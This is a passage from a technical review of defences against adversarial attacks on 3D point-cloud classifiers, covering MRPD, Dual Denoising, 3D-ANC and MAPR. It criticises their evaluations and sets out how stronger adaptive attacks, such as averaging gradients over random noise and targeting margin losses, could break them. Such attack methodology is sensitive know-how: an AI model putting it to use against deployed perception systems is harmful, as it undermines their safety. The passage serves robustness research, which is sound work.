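A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so white-box attacks should do at least as much damage. On ModelNet40, the undefended model fits this expectation, averaging 21.1% accuracy under white-box attacks and 46.9% under transferred ones. But MRPD's accuracy was lower under the transferred version of six of the eight attacks, with a difference of 18.6 points for AOF.

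The most likely explanation is that Gu and colleagues computed the white-box examples against the model without its prompts and gave the same examples to each defence. The DUP-Net tests showed that C&W-style examples such as Perturb's fool their target only by a narrow margin, so even a modest change to the model could make them fail.

Results from a version of MRPD with only the text prompt support this explanation. The prompt changes the class vectors but not the 3D encoder that processes the attacked points, yet accuracy rose from 0.00% to 49.55% under Perturb and from 0.04% to 52.67% under ADD-CD. An attacker with full access could have targeted the new class vectors instead, and would probably have succeeded much more often.

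Alternatively, the attacks may have targeted the finished model but run for too few steps. In either case, the white-box scores overstate MRPD's robustness, and probably that of the adversarially trained model too. When Wu and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained PointNet directly, it scored 25.37% under Perturb and 19.33% under ADD-CD, compared with 68.15% and 68.60% for the adversarially trained baseline here.

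An attacker with full access could at least use whichever set of examples works better. If we take the lower of the two scores for each attack, MRPD averages 65.0% on ModelNet40 and adversarial training averages 60.9%. On the real scans in ScanObjectNN, the averages are 65.1% and 61.7%. MRPD's lead shrinks from 6.7 to 4.2 points on ModelNet40 but stays about the same on ScanObjectNN.

A proper white-box test would be easy to run because the finished model is an ordinary network with a few extra vectors, and the attacker has no filter or random denoising process to get past. Running PGD with many steps on the student, with its prompts in place, would give a score that readers could compare with the PGD-200 results for adversarial training.

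### Adversarial examples in the training data

Gu and colleagues trained MRPD's prompts for 100 epochs on a mixture of clean and PGD-attacked clouds, according to the implementation details in their supplement. MRPD is therefore a form of adversarial training that updates only the prompts and adds losses from the teachers. However, their introduction presents it as a way to avoid "relying on costly adversarial examples", and their pseudocode contains no attack.

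The MRPD paper doesn't give the PGD bound, the number of steps or the share of objects attacked during training, or say whether it generated new adversarial examples as the model trained. The PGD attack in its test was mild on ModelNet40, lowering the undefended model's accuracy from 70.99% to 63.82%. If training used the same settings, the examples were probably quick to generate but not very demanding.

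The claim about training efficiency is also untested, since there are no training times for MRPD or the adversarial baseline. Updating thirteen vectors needs little memory, but the gradient must still pass through the frozen student to reach the point prompt, and PGD steps on the student take no less compute than in ordinary adversarial training.

Gu and colleagues report no version of MRPD trained without PGD examples, so their results do not show whether the teachers can provide robustness by themselves. The teachers may contribute usefully, or most of the robustness may come from the attacked training examples.

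### What each part adds

Gu and colleagues removed some parts of the method and varied the size of the prompts. These are the results on ModelNet40, in percent. The average is over the eight attacks in the white-box test.

| Version | Clean | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full MRPD (10 point vectors, 3 text vectors) | 90.52 | 72.58 |
| No image teacher | 89.99 | 70.24 |
| No 3D teacher | 89.55 | 70.38 |
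| No gate | 90.40 | 70.99 |
| 5 point vectors | 89.71 | 69.91 |
| 15 point vectors | 89.38 | 69.94 |
| 5 text vectors | 89.71 | 70.78 |
| 7 text vectors | 90.88 | 70.81 |
| Point prompt only | 75.89 | 55.16 |
| Text prompt only | 86.18 | 52.37 |
| Adversarial training | 89.95 | 65.89 |

Without the image teacher, MRPD lost 2.3 points but stayed 4.4 points ahead of adversarial training, so most of its lead doesn't depend on that teacher. Removing the 3D teacher had a similar effect.

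Changing the number of point vectors from 10 to 5 or 15 lowered the score more than removing either teacher. Gu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it isn't clear how much the scores vary by chance. They also used these same scores to pick the prompt sizes, which probably makes the full version look slightly better than it is. The other four prompt sizes averaged 70.4%, about the same as the full version without one of its teachers.

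Gu and colleagues removed only one teacher at a time. If the effects of the image and 3D teachers add up, removing both would leave about 68.0%, still 2.2 points above adversarial training. But the drop could be larger, because each teacher may partly compensate for the loss of the other.

The prompts matter much more than any single teacher. Using both prompts brings a smaller improvement than the sum of their separate improvements, although Gu and colleagues write that it brings a far greater one. Compared with the undefended model, the text prompt alone added 31.3 points on ModelNet40 and the point prompt alone added 34.1, a total of 65.3, while both together added 51.5. On ScanObjectNN, the separate gains total 60.2 points, and the combined gain was 57.4.

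The two prompts do complement each other in another way, as the text prompt helped more on the real scans. Alone, it raised clean accuracy from 52.74% to 69.26%, while the point prompt alone raised it only to 53.37%. Average accuracy under attack was also higher with the text prompt, at 44.56% against 35.67%. Gu and colleagues take this to mean that stable class vectors matter more than stable geometry when scans are noisy. It may also mean that the class vectors fitted these scans badly before training.

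### Do attacks lose their force in a picture?

The case for the image teacher depends on the claim that 3D perturbations largely disappear when a point cloud is converted to a depth image, but Gu and colleagues don't measure this directly. The obvious test would be to compare the image teacher's accuracy on clean and attacked objects, or to measure how far an attack moves its feature vector.

Simple geometry suggests that projecting a point cloud into an image doesn't always remove the perturbations. If an object spanning −1 to 1 fills an image 224 pixels wide, a sideways shift of 0.05 moves a point by almost six pixels, and a shift of 0.05 towards the camera changes its depth value by 2.5% of the full range. Such changes may well have little effect on an image encoder, because the attacker didn't design them to affect it. The image teacher would then be resistant to attacks aimed at other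 networks, but an attacker could still target the image encoder by backpropagating gradients through the projection.

MRPD needs only the narrower kind of resistance because it uses the image teacher only during training, when the PGD attacks presumably target the student. If the teacher's vector for an attacked chair stays close to its vector for the clean chair, the student learns to produce similar vectors for both. The 3D teacher can serve the same purpose whether or not attacks transfer to pictures, because it always receives the clean object.

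The removal tests only partly fit the claim. Without the image teacher, accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points under Perturb and 2.7 under KNN, which both shift individual points. The largest drop, 5.0 percentage points, was under AOF. AOF distorts the slowly varying part of a shape, although Gu and colleagues describe it as an outlier-based attack. Such a broad distortion should still be visible in a depth image, so the image teacher may help against AOF simply because it adds another training signal.

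Gu and colleagues also plotted the student's features for attacked objects in two dimensions. Under Perturb on ScanObjectNN, the classes form separate clusters with MRPD and are mixed together without it. This matches the accuracies of 72.24% with MRPD and 0.00% without it, but the plot would probably look similar whether the improvement came from the teachers or from the PGD examples.

### The adversarial-training baseline

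Gu and colleagues list 40,960 extra parameters for their baseline on ModelNet40 and 15,360 on ScanObjectNN, although ordinary adversarial training adds no parameters to a model. These numbers are 1,024 times the number of classes in each dataset (40 and 15), so the baseline probably has a new final layer with one vector of 1,024 numbers for each class. Gu and colleagues don't say whether they also trained the 3D encoder beneath it.

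The MRPD paper also doesn't name the attack used to train the baseline. Wu and colleagues had trained theirs on Perturb, but the description of their published code doesn't list adversarial training, PGD or AOF. We therefore can't assume that the two baselines used the same settings.

If only the final layer was trainable, the baseline is much weaker than the adversarial training that Sun and colleagues tested, which changes every weight. An attack that distorts the encoder's features would distort them just as much after training, and the new layer could only draw different boundaries between them. MRPD's point prompt changes the features. This alone could give MRPD an advantage in a test with examples computed against the undefended model, because those examples would no longer produce the intended features.

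The results would then show that adjusting prompts works better than adjusting a final layer, but not how MRPD compares with adversarial training of the whole model. One could separate the effect of distillation from the effect of the prompts by training the same thirteen vectors on the same PGD examples, with an ordinary classification loss and no teachers.

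## Distillation for recognising classes without labelled examples

MRPD trains its prompts on labelled objects from the classes the finished model must recognise. A zero-shot classifier needs no such examples because it picks the class name whose CLIP vector is closest to the object's features, so a user can add a class by typing its name. This is useful for a robot that encounters objects nobody has scanned and labelled, but ordinary adversarial training is hard to apply to such classes because it needs labelled objects to attack.

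### Matching point clouds to CLIP

From the points of an object x, a 3D encoder f learns to produce the vector c(x) that a frozen CLIP model computes from a picture or caption of the same object. In its simplest form, the loss is

L_align = average over x of ‖f(x) − c(x)‖²

Many systems, including MRPD, use a contrastive loss instead for the same purpose. According to the survey *Foundational Models for 3D Point Clouds* (2025), ULIP uses one to align point clouds, images and text, and OpenShape applies the idea to four combined 3D datasets.

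*ATAC* (2025), a paper on defending CLIP for images, gives the usual formula for turning similarities to the class names' text vectors tᵢ into probabilities:

P(class i) = exp( cos(f(x), tᵢ) / T ) / Σⱼ exp( cos(f(x), tⱼ) / T )

The temperature T is typically 0.01, which turns small differences in similarity into high confidence. Suppose the similarity is 0.31 for "stool", 0.28 for "chair", and much lower for all other classes. Dividing the gap of 0.03 by 0.01 gives 3, so the odds are e³, or about 20 to 1, and the model assigns "stool" a probability of about 95%.

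"Zero-shot" means only that the model has not trained on labelled objects from the test dataset. ShapeNet, a common choice for pre-training, contains many chairs, tables and aeroplanes, so an encoder pre-trained on it has already trained on shapes similar to most of those in ModelNet40.

### Why a good match on clean objects is not enough

The alignment loss depends only on the encoder's output for clean training objects, so an encoder could match CLIP perfectly on all of them and still change its output sharply when the points move by 0.01. In the example above, if the text vectors for "stool" and "chair" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, moving the object's feature vector by about 5% of its length is enough to change the prediction from one to the other. A more robust teacher would not fix this, because the attacker follows the student's gradients. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025)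 also describes CLIP, the teacher here, as highly vulnerable to altered images.

*Learning Robust 3D Representation from CLIP via Dual Denoising* (Luo, Qu and Gao, 2024) tested four aligned encoders on ModelNet40. Uni3D classified 86.3% of clean objects correctly, but only 0.3% after PGD shifted each coordinate by at most 0.01. Accuracy fell from 75.6% to 18.2% for ULIP-2, from 60.3% to 18.0% for ULIP, and from 61.7% to 31.7% for ReCon, which also learns to rebuild hidden parts of a shape.

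The encoders rank differently under accidental damage than under attack. *Adapting Point Cloud Analysis via Multimodal Bayesian Distribution Learning* (2026) tests corruptions such as jitter and missing parts, on which Uni3D averaged 69.7%, ULIP-2 59.6% and ULIP 48.6%. Uni3D coped best with this damage but was the easiest to attack. The encoders differ in size, architecture and training data, so these results don't show that scale itself makes a model more fragile, but scale clearly didn't protect Uni3D from attack.

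### Dual Denoising

Luo and colleagues tried to make the encoder robust without generating adversarial examples. Their network has two branches, and both learn to remove random noise.

The first branch works on the points. It adds noise to a clean cloud z₀:

zₜ = z₀ + σₜ · ε

Here ε is standard normal noise, and σₜ rises evenly from 0 to 0.08 over 1,000 steps, so at t = 500 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.04. Each training step then continues as follows:

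1. Choose well-spread key points on the clean cloud and find the same points in the noisy one.
2. Group each key point with its nearest neighbours, separately in each cloud.
3. Predict the clean groups from the noisy groups, and measure the error with the Chamfer distance.

Other pre-training methods hide some groups of points and train the network to rebuild them. Luo and colleagues consider this task too easy for point clouds because the groups overlap. If a cloud of 1,024 points has 128 groups of 16, each point belongs to two groups on average. The tail of an aeroplane can therefore remain visible even with 80% of the groups hidden, whereas noise disturbs the whole shape.

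The second branch estimates the object's CLIP image feature or text feature. It passes a vector of random numbers through a series of layers, each of which draws on the matching layer of the point encoder. This takes a single pass, unlike PointDP's repeated denoising. During training, the connections between the branches let information through but block gradients, to keep the features from collapsing into a single value. The encoder that receives the attacked points therefore seems to learn only from geometry, while CLIP influences only the second branch.

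The total loss is

L = λₜ · L_points + α · L_features, with λₜ = 1 / (1 + σₜ²)

The weight λₜ, meant to make the model learn more from cleaner clouds, has practically no effect because σₜ never exceeds 0.08, which keeps λₜ above 0.993. Neither term involves an adversarial example. Luo and colleagues trained the network on ShapeNet's roughly 50,000 objects, using CLIP's image and text encoders as teachers.

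To classify an object, Dual Denoising makes N copies, adds fresh noise of level t to each, and averages the resulting features. Averaging a few copies does not provide the kind of guarantee that randomised smoothing does.

### Accuracy with and without an attack

On clean objects, the method reached 69.0% accuracy on ModelNet40, 52.7% on ScanObjectNN's object-only scans and 39.8% on its hardest variant. PointCLIP V2, the best earlier method of similar scale, reached 64.2%, 50.1% and 35.4%. These results may slightly overstate the method's lead, because Luo and colleagues report the best noise level for each dataset (t = 600 for ModelNet40 and t = 100 for the scans).

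The attacks used similarities to the text vectors in place of the classifier's usual scores and pushed each object towards its second-ranked class. PGD and IFGM ran for 50 steps. The C&W attack had no fixed bound and ran for up to 500 steps in each of ten rounds. The table gives percentage accuracy on ModelNet40, with eight noisy copies for Dual Denoising.

| Model | Clean | IFGM, 0.01 | PGD, 0.01 | IFGM, 0.05 | PGD, 0.05 | C&W |
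|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCon | 61.7 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| ULIP | 60.3 | 17.8 | 18.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| ULIP-2 | 75.6 | 29.1 | 18.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Uni3D | 86.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dual Denoising, t = 100 | 68.4 | 33.5 | 43.8 | 3.5 | 13.0 | 8.1 |
| Dual Denoising, t = 500 | 68.8 | 38.5 | 48.1 | 8.9 | 20.2 | 14.6 |

Dual Denoising appears much more robust under PGD than under IFGM, although Luo and colleagues describe the two attacks as basically the same apart from their starting points. Because an attacker can run both and keep whichever works, the comparison here uses each defence's lower score. Dual Denoising with t = 500 scores 38.5% against ReCon's 27.5% at a bound of 0.01, and 8.9% against 3.5% at 0.05. With t = 100 it can fall behind ReCon, as it does at a bound of 0.025, where IFGM cut its score to 9.7% and ReCon's lower score was 13.3%.

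### Noise at inference does most of the work

Dual Denoising differs from the other encoders both in its training and in the noise it adds when classifying. Further tests, using PGD with ten steps and a bound of 0.01, help separate the effects of these two differences. With t = 0 the points receive no noise, although the second branch still starts from random numbers. The figures are percentages for ModelNet40.

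| Copies | Clean, t = 0 | Attacked, t = 0 | Clean, t = 100 | Attacked, t = 100 | Clean, t = 500 | Attacked, t = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.7 | 23.7 | 58.5 | 41.7 | 60.1 | 46.1 |
| 2 | 61.5 | 21.7 | 62.8 | 39.5 | 63.6 | 45.5 |
| 4 | 63.8 | 21.2 | 64.6 | 36.4 | 65.9 | 44.9 |
| 8 | 66.5 | 21.7 | 67.3 | 30.3 | 68.9 | 43.4 |
| 16 | 66.5 | 22.5 | 67.4 | 29.7 | 69.0 | 41.5 |

Without noise on the points, accuracy under attack was 21% to 24%. ReCon's accuracy was 31.7% against a PGD attack with five times as many steps, so the denoising task alone did not produce a more robust encoder. With eight copies, noise at t = 500 doubled accuracy under attack and raised clean accuracy by 2.4 points. On the object-only scans, it raised accuracy under attack from 10.7% to 28.2%.

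CLIP's features can't explain the gain, because the noise-free version uses the same features, as do other encoders that fail almost completely. The noise doesn't reduce clean accuracy because the network learned to handle it during pre-training.

Luo and colleagues also removed each part of the training in turn. Under the ten-step attack, the full method scored 43.7%, the version without feature denoising 42.0% and the version without point denoising 38.3%. They used the best inference settings for each version. They don't say whether the version without point denoising received noise at inference, so the 5.4-point drop doesn't isolate the effect of training.

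The tables also contain an inconsistency. With eight copies and t = 500, the model scored 43.4% under ten steps of PGD and 48.1% under 50 steps, although a longer attack should lower the score at least as much. Either the settings differed in some unstated way or the attack made little progress after its first few steps.

### An attack that averages over the noise

As in the PointDP tests, an attacker can counter the random noise by averaging the gradient over K draws before each step:

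g = (1/K) · Σₖ ∇L( f(x + δ, noiseₖ) )

Luo and colleagues report no such attack, but their results suggest that it would work. At t = 100, going from one copy to 16 raised clean accuracy from 58.5% to 67.4% but cut robust accuracy from 41.7% to 29.7%. If the noise made the model truly more robust, the steadier prediction from 16 copies should have raised both. Robust accuracy probably fell because an attacker who differentiates through 16 copies gets a gradient already averaged over 16 draws of the noise. Without noise on the points, there is little to average away, and the number of copies hardly mattered. At t = 500, the noise is five times as large, so 16 draws remove less of it, and the drop was only 4.6 points.

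As with diffusion purification, the noise doesn't hide the overall pattern of the shifts. At t = 500, a shift of 0.01 in all 3,072 coordinates has a total length about 14 times the size of the noise in any single direction.

The averaging attack is computationally feasible. With eight copies, 50 steps and 32 draws per step, it would need 12,800 passes per object, while the C&W attack that Luo and colleagues ran allows up to 5,000 steps, or 40,000 passes with eight copies. Until someone runs the averaging attack, the robust accuracies of Dual Denoising are best treated as upper limits.

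### The workshop version and adversarial training

Luo and colleagues presented the work again at an ICML workshop in 2025, under the same title but with more emphasis on zero-shot robustness. In the revised abstract, they argue that existing methods do not improve robustness because they align features directly. They report a 7% improvement on clean inputs, which probably refers to ReCon (69.0% against 61.7% on ModelNet40). The method still generates no adversarial examples, and they criticise adversarial training as often inefficient and prone to overfitting.

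The 2024 paper does not back this criticism with results from an adversarially trained model. In the 2021 study by Sun and colleagues, an adversarially trained PointNet kept 37.9% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD at a bound of 0.05. Dual Denoising kept 20.2% under 50 steps of PGD at the same bound, and 8.9% under IFGM. The comparison is unfair to Dual Denoising because PointNet was trained on ModelNet40's labels, but it gives no reason to think that random noise can replace adversarial examples.

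A fair comparison would attack the encoder during pre-training:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of ‖f(x + δ) − c(x)‖² ]

This method adds the inner maximisation from Madry's adversarial training to the alignment loss. Training needs an image or caption of each object but no class labels, so the finished model would still be zero-shot.

Researchers have done something similar with CLIP for images. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) credits TeCoA, by Mao and colleagues, as the first method to improve CLIP's zero-shot robustness through text-guided adversarial training. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* notes that fine-tuning on adversarial images improves robustness on a range of other datasets, but *On the Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* argues that fine-tuning on one dataset can overfit and isn't truly zero-shot. It is unclear whether the benefit would carry over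 to point clouds, since 3D datasets are much smaller.

### 3D models that answer in words

Some newer systems connect a 3D encoder to a language model, which describes the object freely instead of choosing from a list of names. Liu and Cheung (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models*, attacked two of them, PointLLM and GPT4Point, with full access to the weights. Their vision attack alters the object so that the encoder's features differ as much as possible from those of the clean object. Their caption attack works through the whole system to lower the probability of the correct description. Both use HiT's smoothing, so neighbouring points move together.

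GPT-4 judged whether each answer still named the right category. On ModelNet40 objects that the models had first recognised correctly, the vision attack succeeded 85.4% of the time against PointLLM and 92.9% against GPT4Point. The older input defences hardly helped:

| Model | No defence | SRS | SOR | DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointLLM | 85.4 | 82.8 | 84.9 | 80.5 |
| GPT4Point | 92.9 | 89.4 | 91.8 | 83.5 |

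These are attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender. SOR also did badly against HiT's smooth deformations. DUP-Net may undo somewhat more of the attack than the table suggests, because any mistakes it causes itself also count as attack successes. Liu and Cheung did not test adversarial training.

Forcing a particular wrong answer was much harder. The vision attack succeeded only 14.1% of the time on PointLLM and 17.9% on GPT4Point when the target was chosen at random from another category. Luo and colleagues had targeted the second most similar class, which is far easier.

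Liu and Cheung attribute the difficulty of steering captions through the points to the encoder's irregular feature space. They ran the targeted caption attack on ModelNet40 with no limit on the change, first on the points and then directly on the encoder's output. Attacking the output instead of the points raised the success rate from 16.0% to 48.9% for PointLLM and from 20.2% to 67.6% for GPT4Point. But an attacker who edits features directly can also reach combinations that no point cloud would produce. If that extra freedom explains the gap, as it may, a smoother encoder would not necessarily be easier to steer.

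## Reshaping the feature space without adversarial examples: 3D-ANC and MAPR

Dual Denoising uses random noise instead of adversarial examples. 3D-ANC and MAPR, two defences for ordinary labelled datasets, also use no adversarial examples and are designed to change how the classifier arranges its features. 3D-ANC gives each class a direction in feature space, with all the directions equally far apart. MAPR trains the model to keep its prediction steady when the points move slightly.

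### Neural collapse and the simplex

The last layer of a classifier usually holds one weight vector per class, and a class's score is the dot product of its weight vector and the object's feature vector. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports a pattern called neural collapse, which appears when training continues long after the network has learned to classify every training example correctly. The features of each class shrink towards their mean, the class means spread out at equal angles around their common centre, and the weight vectors line up with the class means.

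The resulting arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. For K classes, its vectors are the columns of

M = √(K/(K − 1)) · R · (I − (1/K) · 11ᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, 11ᵀ is a K × K matrix of ones, and R rotates the arrangement into the feature space without changing any angles. With three classes and no rotation, the first vector is (0.82, −0.41, −0.41) and the other two have the 0.82 in second or third place. Each has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5, so they are 120 degrees apart. In general, the cosine of the angle between any two vectors is −1/(K − 1).

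For ModelNet40's 40 classes, the cosine between any two class directions is −1/39, which gives an angle of about 91.5 degrees, barely more than a right angle. A feature of length 1 that points exactly along its class direction lies 0.716 from the boundary with any other class, compared with 0.707 if the directions were perpendicular. The practical benefit therefore comes from the even spacing, since an ordinary classifier may place "desk" and "table" much closer together.

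### How 3D-ANC trains a classifier

The team behind *3D-ANC*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, plotted PointNet's features for clean objects and found that many classes overlapped, even with existing defences in place. They reasoned that an attacker needs only a small push to move an object into an overlapping class. Their remedy is to start with the simplex as the final layer and train the rest of the network to fit it, using the loss

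L_dot = (w_k · h − s)² / (2s)

Here h is the object's feature vector, w_k is the direction of its true class, and s is the largest value their dot product can take given preset limits on their lengths. If both limits are 1, a dot product of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.08, and a perfectly aligned feature gives a loss of zero.

A completely fixed layer suits point clouds badly because the classes are unequal. ModelNet40 has about 900 chairs and fewer than a tenth as many bowls, and some classes, such as night stands and dressers, are hard even for people to tell apart. 3D-ANC therefore adds two things:

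- It trains the rotation R along with the network. All the class directions turn together, so the angles between them stay the same.
- It adds a feature direction loss, −cos(h, own class mean) + cos(h, nearest wrong class mean), and recomputes the class means at every epoch.

If a desk's feature has a cosine of 0.9 with the mean for desks and 0.7 with the mean for tables, the direction loss is −0.2. Turning the feature until the cosines are 0.95 and 0.3 lowers the loss to −0.65. The loss has a weight of 5 and starts after ten of the 60 epochs, once the class means are reasonably reliable. After training, SOR cleans each point cloud before the model classifies it.

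### Results under nine attacks

The first set of tests covers IFGM, Perturb, Add, Drop and AdvPC. The second covers KNN, GeoA3, SI and HiT, which the team groups as shape-invariant attacks. The comparison includes PointCutMix, which replaces some of an object's points with points from another object during training and also uses no adversarial examples. These are average accuracies on ModelNet40, in percent.

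| Model | First five, no defence | First five, 3D-ANC | Shape-aware four, no defence | Shape-aware four, PointCutMix | Shape-aware four, 3D-ANC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 39.5 | 78.8 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 63.6 |
| DGCNN | 27.2 | 80.9 | 22.5 | 49.9 | 54.8 |
| PCT | 47.5 | 77.3 | 32.3 | 49.9 | 56.8 |

On the first five attacks, 3D-ANC beat the next-best defence, diffusion purification, by 30.9 points on PointNet, 34.0 on DGCNN and 15.8 on PCT. It beat adversarial training by more than 50 points on PointNet and DGCNN. 3D-ANC also slightly raised clean accuracy on ModelNet40, for example from 86.2% to 87.1% with PointNet, but on the larger ShapeNet, PointNet's clean accuracy fell from 78.6% to 74.1%.

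3D-ANC's lead on shape-aware attacks depends heavily on the KNN attack, under which it scored about 80% on all three models. Averaged over the other three attacks, 3D-ANC and PointCutMix are almost equal on PointNet (58.1% and 57.5%), and PointCutMix is ahead on DGCNN (53.8% against 46.3%) and PCT (54.4% against 49.5%). DGCNN with 3D-ANC scored only 31.9% under GeoA3 and 28.4% under SI.

The team also measured how well each defence separates the classes, using the silhouette coefficient. For one object this is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the object's average distance to others in its own class and b is its average distance to objects in the nearest other class. Defences with a higher coefficient tended to be more robust. But the team used features of clean objects for this comparison, so the correlation is weak evidence of how far an attack can move a feature.

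### Why IFGM almost stops working

The biggest single gain needs a closer look. Installing the simplex layer, with neither the rotation nor the direction loss, raised PointNet's accuracy under IFGM from 1.6% to 78.5%, a gain of 76.9 points. The same change accounts for 38.1 of the 39.3 points that the complete method gains on average over the first five attacks. (SOR may have contributed, since it isn't clear whether the team switched it off for these tests. On its own, it raised accuracy under IFGM by 22 points.)

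IFGM follows the gradient of a loss, so its success depends on the loss used. The appendix to *3D-ANC* doesn't specify the loss. It describes the other attacks as variants of C&W and adds that the team "may" have used C&W's margin loss, which is the gap between the scores of the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class.

If IFGM maximised the training loss L_dot, its gradient with respect to the feature was

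∇L_dot = (cos θ − 1) · w_k

where θ is the angle between the feature and its class direction, for vectors at their maximum length. At a cosine of 0.9 the gradient has a tenth of the length of w_k, and at perfect alignment it is zero. The attacker then has no direction to follow, which would be another case of gradient obfuscation, as with DUP-Net.

The vanishing gradient may not explain the whole result. IFGM rescales every gradient to a standard length, so a small gradient still works unless it is exactly zero or lost in rounding errors. L_dot is also a reasonable target for an attacker once the feature has started to move. The simplex vectors add up to zero, and so do the 40 class scores, so if the attacker pushes the true class's score below zero, another class must have a higher score.

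With ordinary cross-entropy, the outcome depends on the length limits. If they are 1, a perfectly aligned feature scores 1 for its true class and −1/39 for each of the others. A softmax converts these scores to a probability of only 6.7% for the true class, so the gradient stays large. If the scores were 25 times larger, the softmax would give the true class a probability of almost 100%, and the gradient would nearly vanish.

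A comparison with SI gives another reason for doubt. SI keeps the points close to the surface and moves them by at most 0.08, while IFGM can move them in any direction by up to 0.5. Accuracies are again percentages on ModelNet40.

| Model | No defence, IFGM | No defence, SI | SOR, IFGM | SOR, SI | 3D-ANC, IFGM | 3D-ANC, SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 1.6 | 18.7 | 23.6 | 35.5 | 80.2 | 53.0 |
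| DGCNN | 0.0 | 2.5 | 11.9 | 6.2 | 84.3 | 28.4 |
| PCT | 7.4 | 3.6 | 38.3 | 13.4 | 75.2 | 24.6 |

On undefended PointNet and DGCNN, IFGM was the stronger attack. Against 3D-ANC it was far weaker than SI on every model, by 56 points on DGCNN. SOR explains a little of this, because it removes the outliers that IFGM creates and SI avoids. If both limits apply to each point, though, IFGM could have used any of SI's examples, so on DGCNN it must have missed a great many that work. (If IFGM's limit applies to the whole cloud, it allows an average movement of only 0.011 per point, and the two attacks are harder to compare.)

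The C&W-style attacks may have been too weak for another reason. The appendix lists a single set of weights for their distance penalties. With length limits of 1, the score of a well-fitted object's true class exceeds the others by at most 1.03. If the lead is 10 in an ordinary classifier, an attacker can gain about ten times as much from fooling it and will accept a much larger penalty. The same weight therefore leads to smaller changes when the target is 3D-ANC. Consistent with this, 3D-ANC did worst on all three models against SI, which has a hard limit instead of a penalty, and GeoA3, which adjusts one of its settings over several rounds. The weights should have been tuned for each defended model, and it's not clear that they were.

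### Similar defences for images

Researchers had already tested both ideas behind 3D-ANC on images. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) set evenly spread class centres before training, then trained the model to minimise the squared distance between each feature and its class centre. They argued that dense clusters would give the model enough examples in each region to learn robustly, and they reported significant improvements even under adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked the model with a loss that matched the way it assigns classes, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, fell below 0.5%.

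3D-ANC uses angles instead of the distances Pang and colleagues used, and it adds the rotation and the direction loss, so it won't necessarily fail as the earlier defence did. But that failure shows that a high score under standard attacks is weak evidence that a defence of this type works.

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether the simplex protects a classifier. They trained two image networks for 400 epochs, until the features had collapsed, and attacked them with ten-step PGD. Small changes to the pixels destroyed the features' simplex arrangement. When the attack targeted a particular wrong class, the features moved almost exactly to that class's corner of the simplex.

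Adversarially trained networks also collapsed into a simplex, and their features for attacked training images stayed near the right corners, though more loosely. The collapse was much weaker with TRADES, another robust training method. So a network can have the simplex without being robust, and robust training doesn't always produce a strong collapse.

The original theory doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker either. Papyan and colleagues derived the simplex as the best arrangement when vanishingly small random noise disturbs the features. An attacker disturbs the points instead, and the network may turn a small shift in the points into a large shift in the feature. Each cloud in the 3D-ANC tests had 2,048 points, so a shift of 0.05 in every coordinate has a total length of 3.92. To keep a perfectly aligned feature on the right side of the boundary, the network would have to shrink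 such shifts to less than 0.716, or about 18% of their length. Neither of 3D-ANC's losses limits how much the network magnifies a shift.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), say that anyone proposing a defence must attempt an adaptive attack on it. *3D-ANC* reports no such attempt, and nobody seems to have made one since. The test would be simple. It would attack the margin between the class scores, choose the distance weight separately for this model, and include SOR in the attack's optimisation loop. Until someone runs it, nobody can say how much of the 78.8% would remain against an attacker who knows about the new layer.

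### MAPR: limiting how far predictions move

MAPR (Manifold-Aligned Point Recognition), which Alonso and colleagues published in May 2026, is based on the hypothesis that point-cloud models are fragile because of "manifold misalignment", a mismatch between the geometry of an object's surface and the geometry of the network's features. For example, sliding a few points slightly along a tabletop doesn't change the table's shape, but it may change the features a great deal.

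To measure the mismatch, they define

μ = largest stretch / smallest stretch

where "stretch" is the factor by which the network magnifies a tiny change of the input in a given direction. If it turns a movement of 0.01 into a feature change of 0.5 in one direction and 0.005 in another, the factors are 50 and 0.5, and μ is 100. Alonso and colleagues never compute μ for a real model, so the hypothesis remains untested. The measure also has a flaw, since a network that magnified every movement a thousandfold would have a perfect μ of 1 and still be very easy to fool.

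MAPR gives the network 17 extra numbers for each point. It links the point to its 20 nearest neighbours and estimates the local curvature from how far the point lies from their weighted average. It then repeats the averaging and, after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, records the increasingly smoothed coordinates and a density value. By the published description, however, the density values are always 1 because the averaging weights for each point add up to 1, so four of the 17 features would carry no information.

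During training, MAPR rotates each cloud slightly, adds random jitter and compares the two predictions:

L_cons = average of D(p, q) / ( ‖Φ(X) − Φ(X′)‖² + ε )

X and X′ are the original and altered clouds, p and q are the predicted class probabilities, and Φ stands for the extra features. D is the symmetric KL divergence, ½ · [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)], which is zero when the predictions agree. A small constant ε prevents division by zero. The total loss is the usual classification loss plus λ · L_cons.

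Suppose the prediction changes from 70% chair and 30% stool to 60% chair and 40% stool, so D is about 0.022. If the squared change in the extra features is 0.5, the loss is about 0.044. If it is 5, the loss is a tenth of that, because a change in prediction is more justified when the geometry has changed more.

The smoothed coordinates turn with the object, although Alonso and colleagues describe the extra features as roughly unaffected by rotation. If the smoothed points lie 0.5 from the axis, a 6-degree turn moves each by about 0.05. Summed over 2,048 points and four levels of smoothing, the squared change is about 20, so the loss hardly penalises a prediction that changes under rotation.

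### MAPR compared with adversarial training

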